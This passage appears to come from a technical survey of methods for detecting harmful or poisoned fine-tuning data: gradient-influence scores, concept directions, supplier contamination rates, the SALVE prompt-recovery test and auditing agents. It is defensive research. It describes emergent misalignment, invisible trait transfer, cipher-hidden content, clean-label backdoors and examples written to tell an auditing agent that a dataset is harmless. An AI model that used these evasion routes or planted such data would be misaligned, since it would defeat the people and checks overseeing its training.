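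If harmful data can look ordinary, a trainer can instead estimate what an example would do to the model. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on a training example and $\ell_j$ the loss on a reference example of harmful behaviour. One small training step of size $\alpha$ on example $i$ lowers the loss on example $j$ by approximately

$$\alpha\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_j(\theta).$$

A large positive dot product between the loss gradients of a training example and a harmful answer means that training on the example also makes the answer more likely, even if the two share no words. More elaborate influence scores adjust this product for the curvature of the loss.

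The choice of reference examples matters, because a ranking based only on harmful ones can be useless. At first, He and colleagues used these gradients to rank Alpaca by similarity to harmful examples alone. Training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples, which should have been the safest, produced harmful answers to 53% of requests, slightly more than the 47% for the highest-ranked. When they also subtracted each example's similarity to safe refusals, the figures became 3.8% for the lowest-ranked and 66.5% for the highest-ranked.

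Reddy and colleagues tested gradient scores on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The reference examples were harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned, so the test shows that the method can help trace a known problem to its source. It is weaker evidence that the method could have been used to detect the problem in advance.

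Their experiment on Tulu 3 is closer to normal use. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers in a public safety dataset, then trained three small models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack made each model comply with harmful requests.

| Model | All data | Language-model judge removes 20% | Gradient score removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
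| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter outperformed the judge every time and mostly preserved the models' other abilities, but the attack still worked on every model in at least 30% of cases. Reddy and colleagues use the scores only to rank examples and say they do not need calibrated estimates of influence.

A training example's score for its effect on the model can differ from its score for content. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A safety classifier correctly identified all of them as unsafe. About 45% of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that share. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%,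 and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Deleting bad examples can therefore make a model worse if the remaining ones are more damaging.

In a file that was half good advice and half bad, the classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence score). Yet filtering by influence controlled misalignment at least as well as filtering by the classifier. In the decision rule, the classifier estimates $r$, the probability that an example is bad, while influence is closer to an estimate of $K$, the damage from keeping it. A trainer needs both, and $K$ can differ greatly between examples.

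Influence is slow to compute, but there are faster substitutes. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares influence functions with a method that measures how strongly an example activates a direction in the model associated with malicious behaviour. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 57 seconds with the direction. The faster method worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour of concern, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics.

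On OpenAssistant, a real collection of human conversations, the score that takes little compute did best. Training on all the English data raised a judge's rating of malicious behaviour from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Training on the 5% of examples with the safest scores gave a rating of 0.8 and the same benchmark result. That is an impressive reduction in data, but one average score cannot show which rare skills the model lost without the other 95%.

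### Scoring the source or the whole set

When one process produced many examples, a trainer can score the process. The simplest version gives each supplier its own contamination rate, much as Crowd-BT gives each annotator a reliability. Suppose the trainer starts with a beta(1, 99) prior for every supplier, with a mean of 1%, then checks 50 examples from one supplier and finds five bad. The expected rate for that supplier rises to 6/150, or 4%, which adds about 6 decibans to the log-odds that any unchecked example from it is bad. This makes the supplier's good examples more suspect too, so if it provided most of the Welsh data, good Welsh examples would score worse because of where they came from.

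For data written by a model, Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a set-level test called SALVE. It looks for the system prompt $s$ that makes the original model most likely to have written the whole file. If a teacher with prompt $s^{*}$ produced the answers $y$ to the questions $x$, the average loss under another prompt is

$$\text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, s^{*}) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, s)\big).$$

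The second term measures how far apart the two prompts' answers are. It is zero when $s = s^{*}$ and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. In mixture-model terms, the teacher's prompt defines the contaminating distribution, and the test is an attempt to identify it from the data.

The search is approximate. SALVE first learns a string of numbers that acts like a prompt, then has the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best predict the file. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Another method, which used a language model to propose prompts from samples of the data, did not name the right animal in any of 20 attempts. SALVE also recovered the trait from data that had no visible effect on the student.

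Hu, Koyejo and Potts then diluted the biased sequences with ordinary ones, and SALVE named the animal whenever the mixture still changed the student's preference. SALVE was much less reliable when they created the bias by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of its prompt. This is a serious limitation because a prompt may not describe such a bias well. On preference pairs chosen to make a model flatter users or behave maliciously, at least one of three runs usually produced a revealing prompt. Random pairs almost always led to generic prompts.

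A positive result identifies a suspicious file but not the examples to delete. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) has the same limit. It predicts the effect of an entire dataset before training and leaves identifying single bad examples to future work. A file-level result may be enough for a provider deciding whether to accept a customer's file, but it helps a developer who has mixed 40 sources together only if someone recorded which source each example came from.

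### Comparing against a trusted model

SALVE relies on the original model as a trusted reference. A trainer can also make the comparison with that model after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared features inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. These features are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One of them, which they call a toxic persona, became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on their tests of misaligned behaviour. The feature could serve as an early warning, but they found it by studying models already known to be misaligned, so it may not reveal a new kind of problem.

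The reference model has also learned from such material. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features to pretraining documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Stories about villains are normal training material, so a trainer could hardly call them all contamination.

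Scores from a reference model may also differ from those the model in training would give. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3 with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, and the resulting filter helped larger models from three families. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model worked on others, but not as well as each model's own scores. Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, so a record of which model wrote a file is useful even when the file's contents look harmless.

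*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) combines several of these checks. An AI agent inspects the customer's dataset, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and judges the fine-tuning job as a whole. It detected varied attacks, including ones that hide harmful content in a cipher. According to the paper, the agent may miss clean-label backdoors and better-hidden messages, and an attacker could use added examples to tell the agent that the dataset is harmless.
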